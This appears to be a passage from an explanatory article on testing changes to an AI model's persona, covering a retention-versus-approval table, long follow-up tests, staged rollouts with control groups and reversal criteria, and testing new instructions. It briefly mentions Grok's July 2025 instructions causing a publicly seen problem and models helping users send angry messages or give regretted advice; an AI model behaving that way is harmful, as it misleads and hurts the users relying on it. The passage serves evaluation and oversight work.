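| Of those, people who approve | 600 (75%) | 510 (85%) |
| Approval as a share of the original 1,000 | 60% | 51% |

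The new version looks better if the developer counts only the people who stayed, but worse if it counts everyone who started. The developer should contact the people who left and ask why, since some will have left for reasons unrelated to tone. It could also ask those who stayed whether they later regretted acting on the model's advice or sending a message the model helped them write in anger.

An eight-week test could end after the version being tested has been replaced. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026 and two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. A developer could instead release a version once it passes the shorter tests, keep a randomly chosen group on the previous persona for comparison, and reverse the change if the later results are bad. It should decide beforehand what result would trigger a reversal, because good engagement figures can make a bad result easy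 to excuse.

The short tests also need to cover new instructions, because these can change a persona without any training that would prompt a full review. If xAI had tested Grok's July 2025 instructions on a few hundred hostile threads, it might have discovered the problem before the public saw it.
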